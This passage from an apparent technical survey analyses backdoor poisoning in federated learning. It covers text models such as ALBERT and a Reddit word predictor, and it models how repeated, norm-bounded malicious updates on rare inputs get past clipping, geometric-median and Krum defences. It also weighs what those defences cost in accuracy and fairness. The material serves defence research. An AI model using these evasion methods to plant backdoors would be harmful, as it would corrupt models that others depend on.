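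In this study, the trimmed mean reduced the ASR of the unboosted backdoor from 100% to 5.4%, whereas on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues it had a higher ASR than no defence. The trigger may explain the difference, because it changes three of the detector's least informative input features, which honest training probably uses little. The malicious values for the corresponding parameters would then stand out, and the trimmed mean would remove them because it discards the three highest and three lowest values of each parameter. A patch in a photograph affects many more parameters that honest clients also change. Against Multi-Krum, the unboosted backdoor succeeded completely in five of the ten runs and almost never in the other five. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test RFA.

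### Text models

There is less evidence for language tasks. Dao and colleagues attacked two text models with boosted updates from 10% of the clients over 200 rounds. One was a recurrent network that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, and the other was ALBERT, a compact pre-trained language model that they fine-tuned by federated learning to classify the sentiment of tweets. The malicious clients poisoned all of their training examples, whereas in the image tasks they poisoned less than a third.

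In both cases, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for another 200 rounds after it. On Reddit it fell by less than 1% in the last 50 rounds. ALBERT's accuracy dropped by more than three points when the attack began and then gradually recovered, so an operator might have noticed the start of the attack but would have seen little sign of it later.

These experiments show that text models are vulnerable, including one trained by federated fine-tuning, but they do not compare the two defences. The attack was both boosted and repeated, so it matches neither case in the image tests. Clipping would remove the boost from each update whatever the model, but the attackers could still send updates of the maximum permitted length over 200 rounds. The multi-shot image results are probably the better guide to the effect of clipping here, though the useful threshold would be different.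 ALBERT is also very small compared with current language models, so the results may not apply to them.

The original RFA experiments on text included no backdoors, so they do not fill the gap.

### Agreement and disagreement with other benchmarks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, present FLPoison, a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. They conclude that RFA and similar rules can be effective against simple attacks that send random noise or reversed updates. Later attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates are harder to detect. This fits the contrast between conspicuous and ordinary-looking updates, although these attacks mostly aim to damage the whole model rather than plant a backdoor.

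*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested norm clipping, but not RFA, with 15% of clients malicious. The paper mainly concerns decentralised learning, in which clients exchange models directly, but it includes one comparison with a central server. The task was to recognise a person's activity from smartphone sensors. The attack, Neurotoxin, makes its backdoor last by changing mainly parameters that honest clients seldom change. Clipping again failed against repeated updates that were not unusually long, and the backdoor persisted until the end of the experiment. Multi-Krum reduced the backdoor's ASR to about 20% or less, and the backdoor did not last.

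Their decentralised results differ in detail from those of Dao and colleagues. The next table compares results for clipping on unevenly distributed data. Each decentralised figure is the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the honest clients.

| Attack and dataset | Central server (Dao and colleagues) | Decentralised (Bouchiha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 38.8% |
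| A3FL, FEMNIST | 64.7% | near 100% |
| IBA, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 84.0% |

A3FL did better on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST with a central server, but worse without one. Several differences could explain this. In the decentralised tests on CIFAR-10, the attack ran from round 30 to round 60, whereas the other benchmark trained the model for 2,000 rounds before the attack. Each client also kept half of its own model when combining it with its neighbours' models, which slows the spread of a backdoor. The CIFAR-10 comparison has no undefended runs, so the lower figure of 38.8% may not be due to clipping.

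Bouchiha and colleagues also tested a decentralised form of centred clipping, in which each client clips the difference between each neighbour's model and its own. Its average ASR was 68.5%, the highest of the 13 defences they tested, compared with 50.5% for ordinary norm clipping over the same 12 combinations of attack, dataset and data distribution. Clipping around a client's own model, which changes during training, does not protect the client if that model already contains part of the backdoor.

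Their published comparison adds evidence only about repeated attacks because it leaves out boosted updates. They found boosted updates generally less effective in this setting than the optimised attacks.

*Hammer and Anvil* tests an attacker who knows the clipping threshold and scales every malicious update to exactly that length. According to the paper, clipping could stop this attack only with a very small threshold, which would greatly reduce the model's accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' handwriting test, the attacker also knew the threshold, but clipping stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. The two findings are compatible if honest clients' updates counteracted the backdoor more strongly in the handwriting test.

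## Why repeated poisoning accumulates, especially on rare inputs

Norm-difference clipping and RFA both handle each round separately. The server limits how far the round's updates can move the global model, then sends out the resulting model, including any part of a backdoor that got through, as the next starting point. In the next round, the limit applies to movement from that new point. An attacker who moves the model a tenth of the necessary distance can therefore continue from there in a later round, unless honest training has removed that progress.

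### A simple model of accumulation

Two rates decide whether a backdoor builds up. Suppose that each attacked round adds a distance $c$ in the backdoor direction, and that honest training removes a share $\lambda$ of the existing displacement in every round. The displacement $x_t$ then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + c\,a_{t+1}$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is 1 if the attacker takes part in the round and 0 if not. As in the ten-client example, the backdoor works once the displacement reaches 1. The model is an illustration, and its values of $\lambda$ are not estimates from any experiment.

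If the attacker takes part in every round, the displacement grows towards $c/\lambda$, where honest training removes as much as the attacker adds. In the ten-client example, clipping at 1.5 limits $c$ to 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the displacement passes 1 in the eighth round and eventually settles at 3.

If the attacker takes part in only one round out of $k$, the displacement peaks after each attack and then declines. The peaks settle at

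$$\frac{c}{1-(1-\lambda)^k}$$

With an attack every tenth round and $\lambda = 0.05$, the displacement peaks at about 0.37 and falls to 0.22 before the next attack. It never reaches 1, so the backdoor never works. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the same schedule, the displacement peaks at about 1.6. It first passes 1 at the eleventh attack, 100 rounds after the first.

The choice of rule matters much less than these two rates. The table shows where the peaks settle for the values of $c$ from the ten-client example.

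| Added per attacked round | Every round, $\lambda=0.05$ | One in ten, $\lambda=0.05$ | One in ten, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (clipping at 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.37 | 1.57 |
| 0.11 (exact geometric median) | 2.2 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| 0.10 (plain mean, unboosted update) | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Either defence reduces a single boosted update to one of these small additions, which then fades, but an attacker who submits poisoned updates often enough can still compromise the model.

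Lowering the clipping threshold helps only until it reaches the length of honest updates. Below that, clipping also weakens the honest updates that remove the backdoor. If the server lowers $M$ from 1 to 0.5 in the ten-client example, both $c$ and $\lambda$ fall by half, so $c/\lambda$ stays the same. The backdoor takes about twice as long to build up and to fade. A lower server learning rate has the same effect in the model, which agrees with the slower growth and longer life that Dao and colleagues observed.

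The rate $\lambda$ is small when few honest clients hold the affected inputs. Training directly corrects a wrong answer only if the training data contain that kind of input with the right label. Suppose two of 100 clients have such examples and the server picks ten clients per round. In about 81% of rounds it picks neither of them, and when it picks one, that client supplies only a tenth of the average. If half the clients have such examples, about five of them correct the model in every round. If no honest client has any, the backdoor fades only when honest training happens to change the parameters it depends on. RFA may reduce $\lambda$ further, because a client with unusual data tends to send an update far from the others, and RFA gives such updates less weight.

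### Attackers do not need a majority

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server again picks ten per round. About 67% of rounds include at least one attacker, with 41% including exactly one, 20% two and 6% three or more. Five or more attackers, enough to break the geometric median's guarantee, appear in fewer than 0.1% of rounds, and a 300-round attack has an 82% chance of never including such a round. RFA's guarantee can therefore hold in every round while the backdoor accumulates.

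Each round contains one malicious update on average, so the long-run average displacement under clipping is the same as with one attacker in every round. More generally, if a share $\epsilon$ of equally weighted clients is malicious and each sends an update of length $M$ in the backdoor direction, the average displacement settles at $\epsilon M/\lambda$. The number of clients per round cancels out because a larger round dilutes each malicious update but also contains more of them.

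This favours large fleets of devices. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and $M$ is 1.5, they add 0.00015 per round on average. Over 3,000 rounds, the length of the Gboard run described earlier, these additions total 0.45 even if honest training removes nothing. In a federation of three laboratories, one dishonest member adds 0.5 every round. A backdoor is still assumed to need a displacement of 1, but the distance in a real network could be much shorter or longer.

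### Testing the defences on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails*, by Wang and colleagues, is the main early test of repeated attacks on rare inputs. They call a set of labelled examples a "$p$-edge-case" set if every input in it has probability at most $p$ under the ordinary data distribution, for some small $p$, whatever the labels. They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect.

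They built five backdoors on such inputs:

| Task | Clients in total (per round) | Rare inputs | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
| Tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
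| Reddit word prediction | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word |

The original datasets contain none of these inputs, so honest clients had no examples unless the experimenters supplied some. A person would classify all of them easily. However, the evidence for each backdoor is fairly narrow. For example, the test set for the planes had only 49 photographs, each in four rotations.

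The defence tests covered the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet tasks, with one attacker in every tenth round. The clipping threshold was 2 for the two image tasks and 1.5 for the tweets. RFA ran for up to 500 Weiszfeld passes, compared with its usual three, and used a smoothing constant of 0.00001. Its loose tolerance of 0.1 may have stopped the calculation much sooner.

Ordinary training on poisoned data, without any boost, got past both clipping and RFA. The two defences slowed the backdoor down but did not stop it. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly did stop it, though on the tweets only Krum succeeded. Training on the poisoned data tended to produce updates far from the rest. Krum discards such an update completely, which makes $c$ zero for that round, while clipping and RFA only reduce its influence. (Krum also discarded the updates of honest clients who held correctly labelled Southwest planes, which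 raises a question of fairness.)

Malicious updates that stayed within a suitable norm limit passed every defence tested. Krum sometimes strengthened the attack, because when it selects a malicious update it discards all the honest ones.

### Attack frequency and honest examples

Wang and colleagues also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in 100. In a separate test, they made between 0.5% and 5% of all clients malicious. They found that rarer attacks inserted the backdoor more slowly, and concluded that even a very infrequent attacker succeeds if training continues long enough.

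That conclusion cannot hold in general if honest training removes a fixed share of the backdoor each round, because the accumulation model then limits the displacement that any attack schedule can reach. With $c = 0.15$, an attack in one round out of 100 reaches a displacement of 1 only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0016. Success at that frequency therefore suggests that honest training removed very little of these backdoors each round, or that each attack moved the model much further than 15% of the necessary distance.

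The experimenters tested $\lambda$ more directly by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. They compared cases in which honest clients held none, half or 90% of the examples. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong at one half. For the Athens sentences, they distributed 40,000 or 72,000 correct versions among the 80,000 clients, so honest clients often trained against the backdoor.

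Wider image models and text models with more dimensions were also easier to backdoor. A smaller network has less capacity to learn the backdoor alongside the main task, but it also performs worse on the main task.

### Why Sun and colleagues were more optimistic

Sun et al. and Wang et al. ran digit experiments that are similar enough to compare, with the same number of writers and the same number of clients per round. The average-movement row assumes equal weights and updates of the maximum permitted length.

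| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping threshold | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker takes part | Every round | Every tenth round |
| Largest average movement per round | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Honest clients hold correct examples | Yes | No |
| Attack within the norm limit | Failed | Succeeded |

The attacker in *Attack of the Tails* succeeded despite facing a tighter threshold and taking part a tenth as often, so the strength of the clipping is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that honest clients were better able to correct the backdoor in the test by Sun and colleagues. There, honest clients could hold the targeted 7s with the right label. Those digits probably also resembled many other 7s in the honest data, so training on any of these 7s would have worked against the backdoor. The Swedish 7s look different, and a network can learn to misclassify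 them without changing how it classifies ordinary 7s.

The training settings also differed. Sun and colleagues report a single client learning rate of 0.1. Wang and colleagues started at 0.1 but cut the rate by 0.2% per round, so it fell to 37% of its initial value after 500 rounds. Smaller updates from honest clients remove an existing backdoor more slowly.

Sun and colleagues limited their result to known attacks and pointed out that an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy under a norm bound.

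### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect backdoors, based on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained model misclassify them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small change to the model can have the same effect as the small change to the input.

It concerns a fully connected network with ReLU activations (each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) in which no layer's weight matrix $W_l$ has a norm above 1. Suppose that for each of $m$ rare inputs there is a perturbation no longer than $\varepsilon$ that makes the network give the attacker's label. Let $\rho$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the activations of all examples, rare and ordinary, at layer $l$. If $\rho$ is above zero, there is an altered layer $W_l'$ that gives the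 attacker's label on the original rare inputs, leaves the output on every ordinary example unchanged, and satisfies

$$\|W_l' - W_l\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

The proof changes only this one layer. For each rare input, the altered layer must produce the output that the old layer produced for the perturbed version, so that the later layers give the same wrong label they gave for that version. For each ordinary example, the layer's output must not change. These requirements are linear equations in the weight change, and they have a solution if the activation vectors of all the examples are linearly independent. The smallest solution satisfies the bound.

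For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 rare inputs and $\rho = 0.5$, a change of length 2 is enough. The paper measures the change by its operator norm, but the same steps also bound its Euclidean length, which clipping measures.

A lower bound on the size of the weight change suggests why rare inputs are especially vulnerable. In this construction, the change must be large if a targeted input produces almost the same activations as an ordinary one, because the altered layer must produce different outputs for the two. Inputs far from the ordinary data don't require a large change for this reason.

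A model with no backdoor within this distance therefore has no adversarial examples of the corresponding size at those inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which was then a major open problem.

This is true of the strongest kind of defence, one that would guarantee that no backdoored model exists nearby. A defence in federated learning only has to stop a limited number of malicious clients from steering training to such a model. The theorem does not show that they can reach it under clipping or RFA, but it suggests that the distance may be short, and an attacker can cover it over several rounds.

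The independence condition is also hard to meet, because a layer can have linearly independent activations for all examples only if it has at least as many units as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the layer would need more than 50,000 units. The theorem also does not directly cover the image and text networks in the experiments, because some of their layers were not fully connected.

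A second result, on detection, is that deciding whether a ReLU network agrees with a given labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But this applies to the hardest cases, and a practical check might still find many real backdoors.

### The number of malicious updates

Newer experiments separate the number of attackers from the number of times they attack. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of distributed backdoors, in which several malicious clients work together, often with a split trigger. Earlier work had compared four attackers using pieces of the trigger with one attacker using the whole trigger, and had attributed the better results to splitting. The review adds the missing comparison, four attackers who all use the whole trigger, in a set of 875 training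 runs.

Most of the advantage came from the extra attackers. Adding them raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run of all 30 comparisons, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger had a smaller effect, ranging from -16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers' training was equally well tuned.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the number of boosted updates mattered more than the number of clients sending them. One attacker sent four boosted updates in separate rounds, and in another run four attackers sent one each. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the lone attacker's attack success rate (ASR) was only 6.1 percentage points lower than the group's. An attacker who sent just one update ended up 22.8 points below the group. A server therefore gets a poor estimate of its exposure if it counts compromised clients but not how often they take part.

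In the main experiments, the attackers sent unboosted updates. The server either sampled ten of the 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, or included the attackers in every round for 20 rounds. Under both schedules, the expected number of malicious updates was 20 for one attacker and 80 for four. The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

| Attackers | Schedule | End of attack | 100 honest rounds later |
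|---|---|---|---|
| One | Random over 200 rounds | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four | Random over 200 rounds | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| One | Every round for 20 rounds | 74.0% | 15.8% |
| Four | Every round for 20 rounds | 92.0% | 32.0% |

Four attackers did better than one under both schedules, as the accumulation model predicts. But the model does not explain the last column. If honest training removed the same share of every backdoor, the backdoor with the higher ASR at the end of the attack would still have the higher ASR 100 rounds later. Instead, with four attackers, the concentrated attack peaked higher and then lost far more of its ASR.

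One possible explanation is that malicious training adds little once the model responds to the trigger, which would waste many of the updates in a short burst. In a longer attack, honest training keeps undoing part of the backdoor, and the attackers keep restoring it. Each repair may strengthen the parts of the backdoor that honest training hardly touches, and those parts would remain when the attack ends. If so, the simple model underestimates how long a slowly built backdoor lasts.

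Lian and colleagues tested clipping at the median length of honest updates, combined with noise, but did not test RFA. With four attackers sampled at random, this defence lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.0% to 71.5%. On handwritten digits it lowered the ASR from 92.0% to 0.4%, but that test used ten times as much noise, so the reduction may not be due to clipping.

### After the attack stops

Lian and colleagues distinguish exposure, the ASR while malicious updates are still arriving, from persistence, the ASR after the last one. Of the 19 studies, 12 report no period of purely honest training after the attack. A high ASR during an attack on clipping or RFA may only mean that the attacker keeps replacing what honest training removes. Under the accumulation model, a displacement halves in about 14 rounds if $\lambda$ is 0.05 and in about 69 rounds if it is 0.01.

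Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between schedules in *STAIN-FL*, which studied a system that detects crimes in surveillance video. One of four clients was malicious and trained the detector to treat incidents in poor light as normal. Under plain averaging, the mean peak ASR was 77.1% with continuous poisoning and 56.7% with intermittent poisoning. In one configuration, however, the ASR took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after the intermittent attack and only 53 rounds after the continuous one. The test is small, because the shared test set contains about 190 videos of incidents and only those in poor light count towards the ASR. A detector may also miss some dark scenes without any attack, which would make a 25% threshold hard to interpret.

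The speed of forgetting also depends on how honest clients train. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined four recent attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. The attacks lasted 200 rounds, followed by 4,000 more rounds of training. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened the backdoor's lifespan by 87% for A3FL and by 97% to 100% for the other three. Raising it only to 0.2 also made the model more resistant and left main-task accuracy about the same.

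Some published figures for how long a backdoor lasts therefore depend on the experimenters' choices as well as on the attack. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply to 0.002 when the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it at 0.02 throughout, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

They did not combine faster honest training with clipping or RFA. A higher learning rate usually makes honest updates longer, so the server would have to either raise the clipping threshold or shorten the updates that remove the backdoor. Under RFA, longer honest updates that point in different directions would let one client move the median further. Both $c$ and $\lambda$ could rise, so only an experiment can show whether the backdoor would weaken.

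Several attack papers report much longer lifespans:

- In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during a window of 100 rounds. Without a defence, the ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards.
- In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client's backdoor kept an ASR close to 100% under RFA throughout 2,000 rounds.
- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), both the ASR and its persistence rose as the malicious share of clients grew from 10% to 15% and 25%.

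The attacks' developers ran these tests in settings they chose, and Lachnit and Karame's findings are another reason not to treat the exact lifespans as typical. The results still show that $\lambda$ can be close to zero for some backdoors. The *DOPA* result is the most relevant here because it suggests that one client can defeat RFA without ever coming near a majority.

### Removing what gets through

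The accumulation model suggests that deliberately raising $\lambda$ could also serve as a defence. *Hammer and Anvil* develops a similar idea based on how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Clipping and robust aggregation work against large deviations, but any such rule that still lets the model learn must also accept small enough malicious changes. Attacks designed to exploit this gap broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes only one.

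The proposed remedy is for the server to train the global model briefly on a small set of clean examples after aggregation. This works best against weakly inserted backdoors, the kind that robust aggregation lets through. The three best combinations withstood every attack tested, including one by an attacker who knew the defence and saw all the honest updates in advance.

The amount of clean data and the training method seem to matter a lot. The server in *Hammer and Anvil* had up to 2,000 clean images and used a specially designed learning-rate schedule. When Lian and colleagues fine-tuned a finished CIFAR-10 model in the ordinary way on 100 clean images, the ASR fell only from 87.0% to 86.0%. The model's behaviour on rare inputs is likely to be even harder to correct, because a small clean sample will seldom contain those inputs and so provides little direct correction.

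## What the defences cost in main-task accuracy

Neither clipping nor geometric-median aggregation (RFA) reliably distinguishes malicious updates from unusual honest ones, so both restrict honest clients too. Clipping shortens long honest updates, which slows learning and, if the threshold is tight, also makes the final model less suited to unusual clients. RFA gives less weight to honest clients far from the centre, so it can lose accuracy even without an attacker, though it does not necessarily shorten the server's step.

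### Seven clients against three

Suppose ten honest, equally weighted clients train a model with a single parameter. The best value is 0 for seven of them and 10 for the other three, and every client sends back its own best value in each round. The mean is 3, but the geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median, is 0. The three clients have no effect on the median, which would still be 0 if their best value were 1,000.

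Clipping gives a result between the two. If the global model starts at 0, the seven clients send updates of length 0 and the other three send updates of length 10. With a threshold of 5, the server halves the three long updates and the model moves to 1.5. In later rounds, the seven clients send small updates back towards 0, while the other three updates are still clipped to 5. The model settles at 2.14, where the two groups' updates cancel out.

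| Rule | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Clipping at 7 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Clipping at 5 | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 0 |

Clipping at 7 only delays the model in reaching the mean. Below 7, the model never reaches it, however many rounds are run, because the server would still shorten the three clients' updates there. The final value approaches the median as the threshold shrinks, which fits the link between clipping and the Huber loss. A very tight threshold therefore has much the same bias as the median and also slows training.

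When all the clients' updates point in the same direction, clipping only slows training, and more rounds can make up for the loss. If the model started at -20, all ten clients' updates would increase it. Averaging would take it to 3 in one round, while clipping at 1 would need 20 rounds just to reach 0.

An honest client's update can be large because the client has more training data, as well as because its data are unusual. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that clients with more training examples moved further from the global model in the first round. FedAvg gives these clients more weight by design, and clipping their updates partly offsets that weighting.

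The example exaggerates the geometric median's bias because the clients' updates differ only along one line. In a real network, updates differ in many directions, and where those differences are roughly symmetrical, the geometric median stays close to the mean. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy it loses in practice.

### Accuracy without an attacker

Dao and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the FEMNIST handwriting data under each rule, with no attackers, and averaged the accuracy over the last 30 rounds. The robust learning rate in the last row reverses the server's step for parameters where too few clients agree on the direction.

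| Rule | Accuracy | Aggregation time |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAvg) | 74.8% | 0.35 s |
| Norm-difference clipping | 73.3% | 0.40 s |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 0.36 s |
| RFA | 68.9% | 0.39 s |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.44 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 54.1% | 0.33 s |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% | 0.37 s |

Clipping lowered main-task accuracy by 1.5 points, and RFA lowered it by 5.9. The differences in computing time are negligible, but the times are for a small network on a server that already holds every update. They exclude the extra communication that RFA needs when updates are encrypted.

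Clipping may not have caused the 1.5-point loss. The benchmark's version of Multi-Krum removes as many updates as there are attackers, so without attackers it removes none and should behave like plain averaging. Yet its accuracy was 72.5%, 2.3 points below FedAvg's. A gap of a point or two can evidently arise from chance or some other setting. RFA's deficit is too large to dismiss this way.

The coordinate-wise median did far worse than RFA, probably because it takes the median of each parameter separately. FEMNIST has 62 character classes, and some parameters matter mainly for one of them. If only a few of the 30 writers in a round have useful examples of that character, the median change to those parameters stays close to zero. RFA's geometric median weights whole updates, so it keeps more of what those writers contribute.

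Attack results alone can be misleading, as the robust learning rate shows. It held the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.3% or less in four of the five repeated attacks on FEMNIST, better than any other rule in the benchmark. However, a model trained under it from the start misclassifies almost three quarters of ordinary characters.

### Why the measurements disagree

In the digit test by Sun and colleagues, a clipping threshold of 3 barely reduced accuracy because it was larger than the norms of nearly all the honest updates. Their task also had only ten classes. Dao and colleagues give their threshold only in the published code, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

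Clipping can shorten a large share of the honest updates without greatly reducing main-task performance. In the oilfield system of Aljumaily and colleagues, clipping to the length of the reference update shortened more than half of the honest updates in the early rounds, yet macro-F1 without an attack fell only from 0.708 to 0.697. Similarly, Andrew and colleagues usually got good results from clipping at the median length.

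RFA lost 5.9 points of accuracy in the benchmark but at most 1.4 points in the original tests by Pillutla and colleagues. The losses in the original tests disappeared when all clients had identically distributed data. This is good evidence that they came from differences between clients, as in the example with seven and three, and not from stopping the Weiszfeld algorithm early.

The server learning rate may explain part of the contrast. If the benchmark ran plain averaging at a rate of 0.1 while RFA took full steps, the smaller steps smoothed out differences between successive groups of 30 writers, and RFA's model depended much more on the most recent group. The scoring method also matters, because an early version of the RFA paper compares the highest test accuracy each method reached, which leaves out fluctuations that an average over 30 rounds would include.

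Early evidence also suggested that medians could reduce accuracy on language tasks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their Reddit word predictor without an attack, and it reached 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation, compared with 19.3% with averaging, a loss of about a sixth of the correct predictions. They don't specify which median they used, so the figure may overstate the loss from a geometric median. Their argument applies to both kinds, though. They say federated averaging works well partly because a participant with unusual data can pull the shared model somewhere new, and a median is designed to prevent that.

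### Adding noise to clipped updates

Servers often combine clipping with Gaussian noise, adding a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. The combination comes from differential privacy, but as a defence against backdoors it usually uses much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would require. The literature calls this low-noise version weak differential privacy.

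The privacy argument gives one reason noise might help. With a threshold of $M$ and $n$ equally weighted clients, one client can move the average by at most $M/n$. Noise with standard deviation $zM/n$ typically moves it $z$ times that far along any given direction, including the backdoor direction. With $z$ around 1, the noise in a round roughly hides any single client, honest or malicious. But 50 coordinated clients can move the model 50 times as far as one client can, while the noise stays the same.

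This can't be the whole explanation, because noise averages out over many rounds and a repeated push in one direction does not. The second reason, which is probably more important, is that noise disturbs every parameter, including those a backdoor depends on. Honest clients all have data for the main task, so their training repairs the damage there, but only the attacker repairs the backdoor. In the accumulation model, this would raise $\lambda$, the share of the backdoor that disappears in each round. A backdoor small enough to avoid clipping could therefore still fade.

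The digit test by Sun and colleagues supports the second explanation. Clipping at a threshold of 5 did not stop the attack on its own, but adding noise of 0.025 to each parameter mitigated it without hurting overall performance much. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.16, but the plot labels 0.025 as the standard deviation. The plot's version is closer to the noise levels of 0.001 to 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used later. If the standard deviation was 0.025, the noise in the backdoor direction was far too small to hide the attacker's movement of 0.17 per round, so it must have weakened the backdoor in some other way.

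Noise lowers accuracy because it changes every parameter at once. In a network with $d$ parameters, the noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.025, the length is about 25, more than ten times that of most honest updates in the digit test. The model can tolerate this only because the noise is small in each parameter and honest clients keep correcting it.

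Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in 2018. They tested clipping and noise on the Reddit word predictor with 1,000 participants per round. The attacker knew the clipping bound, which the server sends to every participant, and scaled the malicious updates to stay within it. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Under weaker settings, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants, or 50 of them. With a bound of 15, 50 participants could together move the average by 0.75, compared with 0.015 for one.

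The outcome depended heavily on which sentence the attacker wanted the model to complete. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model did not fit within the bound of 15. For others, the attack worked very well and could still reach 25% backdoor accuracy with noise of 0.1.

The share of attackers does not explain why Sun and colleagues were more successful, since one client in 30 is 3.3%, not far below 5%. The tasks differ more than the shares do. In the digit test, honest training worked against the backdoor, and a threshold could be set above nearly all the honest updates but still too low for the attack to succeed. On Reddit, where people write very differently from one another, there may have been no such threshold.

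### Clipping, noise and an aggregate clip

Aljumaily and colleagues supplemented clipping and noise with an aggregate clip, which limits the change to each parameter separately after averaging. The limit is three times the change to that parameter in the servers' reference update, plus half the reference's root-mean-square change. The table gives the results for the unboosted backdoor, with noise levels stated as the multiplier $z$.

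| Added to the acceptance tests | Macro-F1 without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.708 | 1.000 |
| Clipping | 0.697 | 0.993 |
| Clipping and noise, $z=0.5$ | 0.696 | 0.992 |
| Clipping, noise and aggregate clip, $z=0.5$ | 0.689 | 0.411 |
| The same, $z=1$ | 0.680 | 0.150 |
| The same, $z=2$ | 0.615 | 0.091 |

Clipping and noise gave almost no protection until the servers also clipped the aggregate. With that clip in place, raising $z$ to 1 lowered macro-F1 only modestly, but doubling it to 2 lowered macro-F1 by a further 0.065 and the ASR by only about six points. Even at $z=1$, roughly one in seven attack flows with the trigger were still classified as normal traffic.

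The size of the limits suggests how the combination works. With ten sites and $z=1$, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the length of the reference update. The reference spreads its length over 2,319 parameters, so the aggregate clip allows a change of only about 0.01 times that length in a parameter that the reference leaves unchanged. Clean training probably changes the parameters behind the trigger very little, so the aggregate clip would make any malicious change to them tiny, and the noise would make the direction of that change close to random. The main comparison has no run with the aggregate clip but without noise, so it does not show how much each contributes.

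The combination also did worse than clipping alone when three of the ten sites ran an attack designed to ruin the detector's general performance. Macro-F1 was 0.592 with all three measures at $z=1$ and 0.641 with clipping alone. The trimmed mean did better against the backdoor and still reached a macro-F1 of 0.690 without an attack. Aljumaily and colleagues describe their use of noise as a heuristic defence and do not claim that it provides differential privacy.

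### Who bears the loss

Averaging error across clients can hide most of the harm. In the earlier example, where the best value is 0 for seven clients and 10 for the other three, each client's error is the squared distance between the final model and that client's best value.

| Rule | Error for each of the seven | Error for each of the three | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 49 | 21 |
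| Clipping at 5 | 4.6 | 61.7 | 21.7 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.2 | 91.6 | 27.6 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 100 | 30 |

Clipping at 5 raises the average error by only 3% but the minority's error by 26%. The majority has lower error under every defence than under the mean, so a test set made up mostly of data like the majority's could show an improvement.

Experiments on fairness have mostly examined rules that reject updates. Aljumaily and colleagues ranked the ten sites by how much each site's mix of traffic differed from the servers' clean data, then compared how often the servers accepted updates from the most and least typical thirds. The length limits in the table are multiples of the reference update's length.

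| Rule | Macro-F1 | Accepted, typical sites | Accepted, unusual sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit of 1.5 | 0.688 | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| Length limit of 2.5 | 0.703 | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Length limit of 3.5 | 0.708 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 93.5% | 40.7% |

Going from the loosest limit to the tightest lowered macro-F1 by only 0.020, so the overall score barely reflects the exclusion of the unusual sites. Although these results are for rejection, clipping at 1.5 times the reference length would shorten roughly the same updates that the tightest limit rejected, so the table indicates whose updates clipping would affect. Clipping should harm those sites less, since it keeps an update's direction and part of its length.

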